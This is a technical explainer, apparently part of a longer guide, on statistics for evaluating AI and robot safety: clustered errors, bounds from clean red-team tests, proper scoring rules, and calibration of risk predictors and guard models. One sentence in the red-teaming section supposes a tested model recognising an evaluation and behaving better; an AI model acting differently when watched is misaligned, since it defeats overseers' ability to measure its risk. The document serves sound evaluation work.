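SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ over episodes of (Σ over steps of (y − ȳ))² ]

Here n is the total number of steps, y is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the average of y. The formula adds up the deviations within each episode before squaring them, so unsafe steps in the same episode raise the standard error more than the same number spread across episodes. In the earlier example with ten runs of 20 unsafe steps, the ordinary standard error is 0.007 percentage points and the clustered one is 0.031. Miller found a similar effect in real data. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three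 times the ordinary one.

Developers can get an interval without this formula by resampling whole episodes, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw 1,000 episodes at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep every step of each episode they draw. They recompute the violation rate, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) resamples whole data-analysis tasks because the turns within a task are not independent. The method fails when there are no violations, since every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The exact bound, with episodes as the trials, is appropriate in that case.

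Episodes may not be independent either, if several of them use the same task or layout. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average rate over M tasks, each run N times, into two parts:

Variance = (τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N) / M

Here ρ is the true rate on one task and τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks. More runs of the same tasks shrink only the term that contains N. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of a collision in one of every ten layouts and no risk in the others, for an overall rate of 5%. With 300 episodes, running 300 layouts once each gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while running 30 layouts ten times each gives 2.9 points.

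The difference matters most when a test finds no violations. If developers want a claim about new layouts, 300 episodes without a violation in 30 layouts can only guarantee an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate, because the test may have missed every dangerous layout. If the robot will work only in those 30 layouts, repeated runs in them are enough.

A claim about a training method needs another level of resampling, because two training runs with different random seeds can produce policies with different violation rates. Developers should resample the seeds first, then the episodes within each chosen seed. Tomilin and colleagues found that, averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrow, but it widened when 17 more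 seeds were added. A claim about one saved checkpoint doesn't need several training seeds, but that checkpoint's violation rate is weak evidence of what the next training run will produce.

Comparing a policy with the filter on and off is easier if both versions face the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out. *NOMOS* resamples tasks in such pairs, and its 95% interval for the gain in safe completion in retail is 2.0 to 11.8 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues treat their 600 episodes per version as independent, although they came from ten tasks and three seeds. Their interval of about 1.4 points either side of a 3% collision rate may therefore be too narrow.

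### How much evidence a clean result provides

The rule of three gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a test should change someone's beliefs. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.) Kaur compares an elevated harm rate, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s. After n harmless answers, the likelihood ratio is:

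Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the test provided no evidence, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it cut the odds tenfold. Kaur's main examples set p_s at half of p_u and use 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark called AdvBench:

| After 520 harmless answers | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
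|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Probability of the higher rate, if it began at 50% | 7% | 44% |
| Chance of this result at the higher rate | 0.5% | 59% |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |

The test is therefore strong evidence against a 1% harm rate and weak evidence against a 0.1% rate. The last row comes from solving the equation for n, where τ is the required likelihood ratio and r is p_s/p_u:

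n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

The right value of τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, τ should be 0.01. That requires 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

Solving for the harm rate instead gives the lowest rate that a test of a given size can provide much evidence about. Kaur puts this at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful answer in 72,000, for a test of 100,000 prompts. Below that rate, even if all 100,000 answers were harmless, the result would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

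The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. It may be reasonable for prompts that need careful grading, but Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million simulated steps, enough for 2.5 million episodes of 200 steps. A test of that size would lower the boundary by a factor of 25, but only for behaviour in the simulator.

Kaur's result also requires approximately independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If each template has ten prompts and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the variance of the measured rate is 1.9 times what it would be with independent prompts, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. This correlation makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate and raises the boundary.

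Evaluators can easily lose track of what counts as a trial. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so these figures give a rate per prompt but not per response. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

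The other assumption is that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter judge counts more answers as harmful, which raises the measured rate and can make it high enough for a test to detect. But results from two judges can't be pooled as if both had counted the same event. If a judge misses violations, a test with no flags is also weaker evidence of a low rate. For example, if the judge catches only half of violations, 3,000 episodes without a flag give an upper bound of 0.2% on the true rate instead of 0.1%.

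Better methods of provoking harmful behavior can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring the 90% rate would require a model already known to be unsafe. If the model under test recognizes the campaign and behaves better as a result, a failed campaign is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

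### What rare violations leave for calibration

A low violation rate makes a risk predictor harder to check. At a rate of 0.1% per episode, 3,000 episodes contain about three violations, which is too few to compare predictions with frequencies at several levels of risk. In the running example, 20 of the 50 pairs with a predicted risk of 0.30 led to a violation. The exact 95% interval for their true rate is 26% to 55%, so even with 50 pairs, the prediction could still be right. If the policy improved until only five pairs in 1,000 had that prediction, and two of them led to violations, the interval would be 5% to 85%.

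Developers can produce more violations on purpose. Zhong and colleagues ran an under-trained policy so that about 12% of the examples for their risk predictor would be failures. This gave them enough failures to test the predictor's calibration, but the result may not carry over to a better policy.

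## What do the Brier score and the log score measure?

With an outcome for every state–action pair, developers can grade each prediction and average the grades. The two usual grades are the Brier score and the log score. For n pairs with predicted risks q_i and outcomes y_i (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the formulas are:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (q_i − y_i)²

Log score = −(1/n) · Σ [y_i · ln q_i + (1 − y_i) · ln(1 − q_i)]

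Lower is better for both scores. For each pair, the log score is −ln q if a violation follows and −ln(1 − q) if none does. Suppose the predicted risk q is 0.80. The Brier score is then 0.04 and the log score 0.22 if a violation follows, compared with 0.64 and 1.61 if none does. Machine-learning researchers usually call the log score "cross-entropy" or "negative log-likelihood", and they train many classifiers to minimize it.

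The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", which meant forecasting something other than what they believed to get a better score. In one of his examples, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, or 0.44 by saying 20% every time.

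Brier's formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The modern version for yes-or-no outcomes counts only one of them and gives half the value, so developers should check which version a published score uses. The log score comes in two units, nats for natural logarithms and bits for logarithms to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the log score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

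### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists both scores as strictly proper. For a yes-or-no outcome, the proofs are short. Let p be the true probability of a violation and q the prediction. The expected Brier score is:

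p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The prediction affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The second term comes from uncertainty in the outcome, and no prediction can reduce it.

The expected log score is −p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is:

(q − p) / [q(1 − q)]

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score has its only minimum at q = p.

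Some natural-looking scores fail this test, including the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), so whenever the true risk is below one half, the best report is zero. In the running example, the predictor would score 0.081 on this measure, while a useless one that output zero for every pair would score 0.066 and appear better. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that the "linear score", which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is intuitively appealing but improper.

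### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In the running example, the Brier score is 0.0475 and the log score is 0.179 nats. Neither number shows how much of the score comes from poor calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy solved this problem for the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by splitting it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

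Let N be the number of pairs, n_k the number that received the prediction q_k, o_k the observed frequency of violations among them, and ō the base rate. The terms are:

Reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − q_k)²

Resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²

Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The reliability term is the average squared gap between predicted and observed frequency, so despite its name, a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies spread around the base rate, and a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the test set's outcomes, so no predictor can change it.

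| Predicted risk | Observed frequency | Share of pairs | Adds to reliability | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 80% | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 12% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0056 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| All | 0.066 | 100% | 0.0018 | 0.0160 |

With an uncertainty of 0.0616, the total is 0.0018 − 0.0160 + 0.0616, which is 0.0475 when calculated from the unrounded terms. The group at 0.80 has the worst calibration, but it contributes more than half of the resolution because its violation rate is far above average.

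The perfectly calibrated predictor from earlier, which outputs 6.6% for every pair, has reliability and resolution terms of zero, so its Brier score is 0.0616. Its log score is 0.243. The running example's predictor is less well calibrated but scores better on both measures. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

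The two kinds of error also need different remedies. In a presentation on verifying weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. If developers replaced the four outputs here with 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60, the Brier score would fall only from 0.0475 to 0.0457. To do much better, the predictor would have to distinguish between pairs within the groups, for example by identifying which of the 800 "safe" pairs led to the 16 violations. That takes better inputs or a better model. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves more generally that a better-informed forecaster has better resolution.

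### The same split for the log score

The 2008 paper also shows that every proper score has such a decomposition. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple way to calculate it, which requires scoring three sets of predictions on the same outcomes:

1. the original predictions;
2. the recalibrated predictions, which replace each output with the observed frequency for its group;
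3. a reference prediction, usually the base rate for every pair.

Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. In the running example, the three log scores are 0.1787, 0.1713 and 0.2432, so reliability is 0.0074, resolution is 0.0719 and uncertainty is 0.2432. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the first score, 0.0074 − 0.0719 + 0.2432 = 0.1787.

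Most risk predictors output a continuous range of values, so analysts must group similar predictions before they can calculate observed frequencies. Siegert explains that Murphy's three terms may then not add up to the actual Brier score, because they describe a predictor that outputs each group's average prediction. For example, suppose a group contains equal numbers of pairs with predictions of 0.10 and 0.30, and each prediction equals the true probability. The group's expected Brier score is 0.15, but a predictor that gave every pair 0.20 would have an expected score of 0.16. Siegert's method includes the difference in the reliability term, but other analysts have assigned it to resolution. Published values of these terms are comparable only if the analysts grouped the predictions and handled the difference in the same way.

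Small groups cause a larger problem. If every pair has its own predicted value, each group contains one pair and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The "recalibrated" predictions then match the outcomes exactly and score zero, which wrongly implies that recalibration could make the predictor perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition generally overstates what recalibration could achieve. This happens because chance differences between predictions and frequencies look like correctable errors.

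Even if the predictor's four values were exactly right, chance would produce an average reliability term of Σ q_k(1 − q_k)/N, which is about 0.0005 with 1,000 pairs. The measured 0.0018 is well above that. With 100 pairs, chance would produce about 0.0047, so a measured term of 0.0018 would be no evidence of miscalibration.

### How the scores weigh errors

Two of the predictor's errors make a useful comparison. It outputs 0.01 where the observed frequency is 2%, and 0.80 where it is 60%. The two scores treat these errors very differently:

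| Error | Pairs | Added Brier score | Added log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% predicted, 2% observed | 800 | 0.00008 | 0.0031 |
| 80% predicted, 60% observed | 30 | 0.0012 | 0.0031 |

The two errors worsen the log score by about the same amount, but the second worsens the Brier score 15 times as much as the first, even though it affects far fewer pairs. The Brier score depends on the difference between the predicted and true risks, which is only one percentage point for the first error. The log score is more sensitive to their ratio when both are close to zero, and in the first error the true risk is twice the predicted one.

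The scores also differ in how they penalize overestimates and underestimates. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that the Brier score penalizes both equally when they are the same size, while the log score gives a larger penalty to the error that makes the more likely outcome look too certain. If the true risk is 10%, predictions of 5% and 15% both add 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, but the 5% prediction adds 0.021 to the expected log score, almost twice the 0.011 added by the 15% prediction. For risks above 50%, a violation is the more likely outcome, so the log score penalizes overestimates more.

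Developers who prefer false alarms to missed violations might therefore choose the log score. However, its asymmetry comes from the logarithm and doesn't reflect how harmful a collision or a needless stop is. The score is also strictly proper, so overestimating a risk that is known exactly makes the expected score worse.

Gneiting and Raftery give a more general explanation, based on work by Schervish. If many users of the same predictor each block an action when its predicted risk reaches a different threshold t, a proper score can be written as a weighted sum of their losses. A prediction of 1% instead of 2% misleads only the users whose thresholds are between those values. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about 68 at a threshold of 1.5% and 4.8 at 70%. The log score is therefore more informative when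 the blocking threshold will be very low, and the Brier score when the threshold could be anywhere.

### Rare violations and the base rate

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an American experiment in tornado forecasting from 1884. J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct, but tornadoes are rare, so always forecasting "no tornado" would also have been right very often.

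Proper scores don't remove this problem entirely. If the base rate fell from 6.6% to 0.66% during training, the Brier score of a predictor that always output the current base rate would fall from 0.0616 to 0.0066, and its log score would fall from 0.243 to 0.040. A chart of scores by checkpoint would appear to show a large improvement, even though the predictor still couldn't distinguish riskier actions from safer ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of situations. Developers can test whether a new risk predictor is better than the last one by scoring both on the same state–action pairs and outcomes.

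The Brier score is also insensitive to errors among very small probabilities. Suppose every action has a true risk of 0.1% and the predicted risk is 0.01%, a tenfold underestimate. This prediction's expected Brier score is less than 0.1% worse than that of a correct prediction, while its expected log score is 18% worse. However, the log score depends heavily on a few pairs. In the running example, the 16 violations at a predicted risk of 0.01 account for 1.6% of the pairs and 41% of the total log score, so a few more or fewer violations in another test would change the score noticeably.

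A common way to allow for the base rate is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference prediction:

Skill = 1 − (predictor's score / reference score)

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the reference has a skill of 0. With the base rate as the reference, the running example's predictor has a skill of 0.23 on the Brier score and 0.27 on the log score.

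The choice of reference matters a lot. Siegert argues that the overall average is often a poor one, because anyone could make a better forecast from obvious patterns. The warehouse robot from earlier had collisions after 1% of pairs at night and 30% by day. With 1,000 pairs from each shift, a predictor that used only the time of day would have a Brier skill of 0.16 relative to the overall rate. A better reference would be each shift's own base rate, estimated from earlier data because nobody knows the test set's base rates in advance.

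Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score, so a forecaster can sometimes improve the expected skill score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Developers should still use the raw scores to choose between predictors, and publish them along with the skill scores.

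### Infinite scores

If a predictor assigns a probability of exactly zero to a violation that then happens, the log score is infinite. One such prediction makes the average infinite, however good the others are. Exact zeros are easy to produce by accident. A predictor that counts unsafe outcomes in 16 repeated runs will output zero whenever it sees none. A neural network can also output exactly 0 or 1 when the computer rounds an extreme value.

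Programmers usually avoid this by clipping, which means replacing any probability below a small limit ε with ε, and any probability above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose the running example's predictor output 0 instead of 0.01 for its 800 safest pairs, 16 of which led to violations:

| Clipping limit ε | Log score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.208 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.355 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.650 |
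| No clipping | infinite |

The base-rate predictor scores 0.243. The predictor looks better than the base-rate predictor with the first clipping limit and much worse with the others. Its Brier score would be 0.0477 without clipping, almost the same as the original 0.0475.

Developers therefore need to fix ε before they see any scores, use the same value for every checkpoint, and report how many predictions it changed. They should set ε well below the smallest risk that matters to them. With ε = 0.001, predictions of one in a thousand and one in a million receive the same score. It is even better to prevent exact zeros in the predictor itself, for example by adding a small number to each count before calculating a frequency, because developers then score the same probabilities that the system uses.

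The log score is also harder to use in statistical guarantees because it has no upper limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) calculates upper bounds on a judge model's error on new examples. The bound combines the judge's error on its training examples with a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe its fine-tuning. It requires the loss on each example to be between 0 and 1, which is true of the Brier score but not of the unclipped log score.

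Lamb and colleagues say that their bound on the Brier score certifies calibration as well as accuracy. This is true in a weak sense, because uncertainty minus resolution can't be negative, so the reliability term can't be larger than the whole Brier score. A bound of 0.05 would thus limit the typical gap between predicted and true frequencies to √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. This guarantees very little for rare violations, because a judge that always output zero would also meet the bound whenever fewer than 5% of answers were unsafe. The bound is also guaranteed only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

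### When the scores disagree

In 2026, Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guard models on seven public data sets. They reported the Brier score, the log score and the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. The table gives the averages of these measures for three of the guards, multiplied by 100. The last guard, their own, estimates how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting the label directly.

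| Measure | Llama-Guard 4 12B | Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | LLaDA-Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 12.74 | 25.77 | 8.75 |
| Brier score | 12.65 | 20.71 | 8.45 |
| Log score | 168.65 | 62.58 | 32.56 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best result of all thirteen guards on every measure. Llama-Guard 4 is clearly better than Granite Guardian on the first two measures but far worse on the third. A guard that always gave a 50% chance of "unsafe" would have a Brier score of 25 and a log score of 69.3 on this scale. Llama-Guard 4 is the only one of the thirteen with a worse log score than that.

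The most likely explanation is that Llama-Guard 4 makes fewer mistakes but is extremely confident when it makes them. A completely confident mistake has a Brier score of 1, the maximum, while the log score has no maximum. If Llama-Guard 4 were almost completely confident about everything, its Brier score would be close to its error rate, about one in eight. For its overall log score to reach 1.69 nats, its mistakes would then have to average about 13 nats each, which means giving the correct label a probability of around one in 600,000.

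The results on one data set of only harmless prompts fit this explanation. Llama-Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of the prompts, and its ECE was 7.0%, about what a guard with that error rate would get if it were nearly 100% confident every time. Granite Guardian did far worse, flagging 72% of the same prompts, but its average confidence was at most 93%. The log score for a mistake made with 93% confidence is only 2.7 nats.

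Labeling errors could also contribute to a pattern like this, since a guard that is confident and right gets the full penalty for a mistake when the annotator was wrong. If 1% of labels were wrong and a guard gave each of them a probability of one in a million, those labels would add 0.14 nats to its average log loss. The clipping limit also affects the average because it sets the maximum penalty for a mistake. One of the seven data sets may also account for most of the average loss. Developers can check for all of these by sorting the individual examples by log loss and reading those with the highest values.

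The direction of a guard's errors matters more for safety than its average score. If the guard assigns a risk of one in a million to an unsafe answer, no practical blocking threshold will stop that answer. If it confidently rates a harmless answer as unsafe, that answer will be blocked at almost any threshold. Developers can distinguish these two errors by averaging the log score separately over violations and non-violations.

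Developers can also test whether overconfidence is the main cause. A common correction, called temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of each prediction's odds by the same constant. With a constant of 3, a prediction of one in a million becomes 1%. The order of the predictions stays the same, so the guard separates safe from unsafe answers as well as before. If the log score improves greatly on examples that weren't used to choose the constant, the main problem was overconfidence. If the score stays poor, the guard is probably ranking many unsafe answers below safe ones, which rescaling won't fix.

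## How is a reliability curve built from state–action pairs?

The Brier and log scores combine all of a predictor's errors into one number. A reliability curve shows at which levels of risk the errors occur, by plotting how often violations happened against how often the predictor expected them. Developers build one in five steps:

1. Collect state–action pairs that played no part in training or adjusting the predictor, each with its predicted risk and its outcome.
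2. Sort the pairs by predicted risk.
3. Divide the sorted list into groups with similar predictions, called bins.
4. For each bin, plot the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of violations on the vertical axis.
5. Add the number of pairs in each bin and an interval around each frequency.

A point on the diagonal means that the average predicted risk matches the observed violation rate. Above the diagonal, violations were more common than predicted, and below it they were less common. Some plots place each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the average prediction, which can make an accurate predictor look wrong. If most predictions in a bin from 0 to 10% are close to 1%, plotting the point at 5% will make an accurate predictor seem to overestimate risk.

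The running example needs no binning because its predictor outputs only four values:

| Predicted risk | Pairs | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.2% |
| 10% | 120 | 10% | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| 30% | 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 80% | 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |

These are Wilson intervals, a common approximation. The exact method gives slightly wider ones, such as 41% to 77% for the last row. The ten-point gap at 30% could easily be chance, but the one-point gap at 1% probably isn't, because it is based on 800 pairs. The last interval is very wide because it is based on only 30 pairs, but it still excludes 80%.

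A curve with many bins will usually have a few points that look wrong, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. With ten bins and 95% intervals, at least one interval will miss the predicted value about 40% of the time. The intervals also assume that pairs are independent, so developers who take several pairs from each episode should compute the intervals by resampling whole episodes instead.

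### Choosing the bins

For a predictor with continuous outputs, someone has to decide where each bin starts and ends, and this choice can change the curve. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different curves. With ten bins, the curve had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%.

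Equal-width bins work badly when most risks are near zero. Suppose a predictor assigns a risk of 0.1% to 400 pairs and 5% to another 400, and violations follow 8 pairs in the first group and 12 in the second. A bin from 0 to 10% contains all 800 pairs, with an average prediction of 2.55% and an observed frequency of 2.5%. Its point lies almost exactly on the diagonal, although the predictor underestimated the first group's risk by a factor of 20.

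Equal-count bins would separate those two groups, but they would hide errors at the other end of the scale. If developers divide the 1,000 pairs of the running example into ten bins of 100, the top bin contains all 30 pairs at 80%, all 50 at 30%, and 20 of those at 10%. If two of those 20 led to violations, the bin's average prediction is 41% and its observed frequency is 40%, which are close because the predictor's two largest errors cancel out.

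*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges neighbours until each bin has enough forecasts, aiming for roughly equal counts. No merged bin may span more than ten percentage points, which keeps the sparse upper range from being merged into one broad bin. A risk predictor's outputs are skewed in the same way, so this is a sensible default for safety critics too.

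Logarithmic axes make small risks visible. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, the gap between 1% and 2% takes up a hundredth of the length. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, every doubling takes up a tenth. But the gap between 60% and 80% shrinks to about 4% of the axis, so both versions are worth drawing. A bin without violations can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, but developers can plot the upper bound on its rate instead. *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing* (2025) uses ordinary axes for the curve and a logarithmic one for the counts below it, because low probabilities vastly outnumber high ones.

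### Curves without hand-chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose CORP, a method that determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the true risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. Each distinct prediction starts as its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher violation frequency than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the frequency. It stops when the frequency no longer falls from any bin to the next.

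For example, six pairs in order of predicted risk might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second pair had a violation and the third didn't, so they merge into a bin with a frequency of one half. The fourth had no violation, so it joins them and the frequency drops to one third. The final frequencies are 0 for the first pair, one third for the next three, and 1 for the last two. Each merged bin appears as a flat segment on the plot. The running example would not change, because its frequencies already rise from 2% to 60%.

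Statisticians call this isotonic regression. Two analysts with the same data will get the same curve, so they aren't tempted to try several bin widths and publish the most flattering result. They still need enough data. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that when predictions are continuous, the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many pairs. When predictions take only a few fixed values, halving the error takes four times as many.

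They also offer two ways to show uncertainty. A confidence band surrounds the curve and shows where the true frequencies probably lie, like the intervals in the table above. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far the curve would deviate by chance if the predictor were calibrated. With 30 pairs and a true risk of 80%, chance would plausibly produce 19 to 28 violations, so the 18 in the running example fall just outside the band.

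The assumption that risk never falls as the prediction rises may not hold for logged outcomes when a safety filter is involved. Suppose the log wrongly gives the 30 actions predicted at 80% the safe outcomes of their replacements, as in the earlier example. The observed frequency then drops from 40% at a prediction of 30% to zero at a prediction of 80%, a sign that something is wrong. CORP would hide this drop by merging the two bins into a flat segment at 25%, so developers should also look at a simple binned plot.

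A reliability curve can also be used to convert between predicted and actual risk. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), an automated weather forecast was too low in part of its range. Someone who wanted to act at an actual chance of 40% should have acted when the forecast reached about 23%.

### Grouping pairs by kind of state and action

"Binning by state–action pairs" can mean treating each pair as one data point and binning it by its predicted risk alone, as in the curves above. It can also mean first sorting the pairs by kind, such as fast moves near a person, and drawing a separate curve for each kind.

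The empty aisles and busy crossings showed earlier how a pooled group can hide opposite errors. Suppose instead that the 120 pairs with a predicted risk of 10% divide like this:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Violations | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast move near a person | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | 12% to 38% |
| Everything else | 80 | 3 | 3.75% | 1.3% to 10.5% |
| All | 120 | 12 | 10% | 5.8% to 16.7% |

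If the system blocks actions with a predicted risk of 15% or more, it allows all 40 fast moves, although their real risk is probably above that limit. Recalibrating from the predictor's output alone can't fix this, because the output is 10% for both kinds of move. Developers have to either train the predictor to distinguish the two kinds or recalibrate each kind separately.

The kinds of state–action pair must depend only on what the system knew when it made the prediction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two cities. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in the other. Over ten days, it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the rainy city complains that 80% was far too high for the days that turned out sunny. But nobody could have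 identified those days beforehand, so the complaint doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. For the same reason, "actions that led to a collision" is not a useful group for a calibration check.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term multicalibration for predictions that are approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one state–action pair can count as a fast move, a move near a person and a move on a wet floor. They explain that calibration within every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample. They therefore include only groups that are large enough and that a simple rule can identify from the data.

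Checking even a modest list of groups takes many state–action pairs. Estimating a risk of 10% to within three percentage points takes about 380 pairs. Ten kinds of action and ten levels of predicted risk would need about 38,000 pairs if the pairs were spread evenly, and more in practice because they never are. Estimating a risk of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 pairs for just one bin of one kind of action.

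For ordinary calibration, the number of examples needed to learn a predictor grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted average error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. With a fixed list of groups, the number of examples again grows with 1/ε². However, the simple method behind that result estimates a separate risk for every combination of groups, and ten overlapping groups can have 1,024 combinations.

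*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also warns that a large error in a small group can look tiny in a measure that weights groups by size. In the running example, fast moves are 4% of the pairs, so their 12.5-point gap would add only half a point to such a measure. The paper therefore also reports the error of the worst group after adjusting for its size. But *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) finds that a measure that doesn't allow for chance reflects noise in the smallest groups. It is safest to publish each group's counts with its interval, so that readers can see which gaps are supported by enough data.

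*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) turns the idea into a pass-or-fail procedure. A system that uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway, for example, might give accurate uncertainty estimates overall but not at dusk, so the procedure divides the test data by features like time of day and tests each part separately. The test is one-sided, so a system that overstates its uncertainty passes. For a risk predictor, the curve must therefore lie on or below the diagonal.

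Valentin allows a margin of 10% and estimates by simulation that each group needs about 10,000 samples to keep the chance of failing a perfectly calibrated model at or below 1%. The simulation used predictions of a continuous quantity, so 10,000 is only a rough guide for yes-or-no outcomes. Even at 1% per test, a perfectly calibrated model checked on 50 independent groups has a 39% chance of failing at least one. Valentin therefore compares the number of failures with what would be expected by chance, instead of requiring none.

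Someone still has to choose the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) argues that companies have made little use of multicalibration partly because existing methods require people to specify the groups by hand, which they often find difficult. Choosing them may be easier for safety rules than for advertising or lending, because engineers usually have some idea of what makes an action dangerous. They might start by grouping a robot's actions by speed, load and distance from the nearest person, and a language-model agent's actions by the type of tool and whether the agent can undo them.

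### Actions missing from the curve

A curve built from the current policy's episodes includes only actions that the policy chose and the filter allowed. If the filter blocked actions at a predicted risk of 50%, the running example's curve would end at 30% and omit the point where the predictor overestimated most. Many published checks have this limit. For example, the robot controller in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates many sequences of commands but executes only the first command of its chosen plan, so the calibration check compares predictions with outcomes only for that step.

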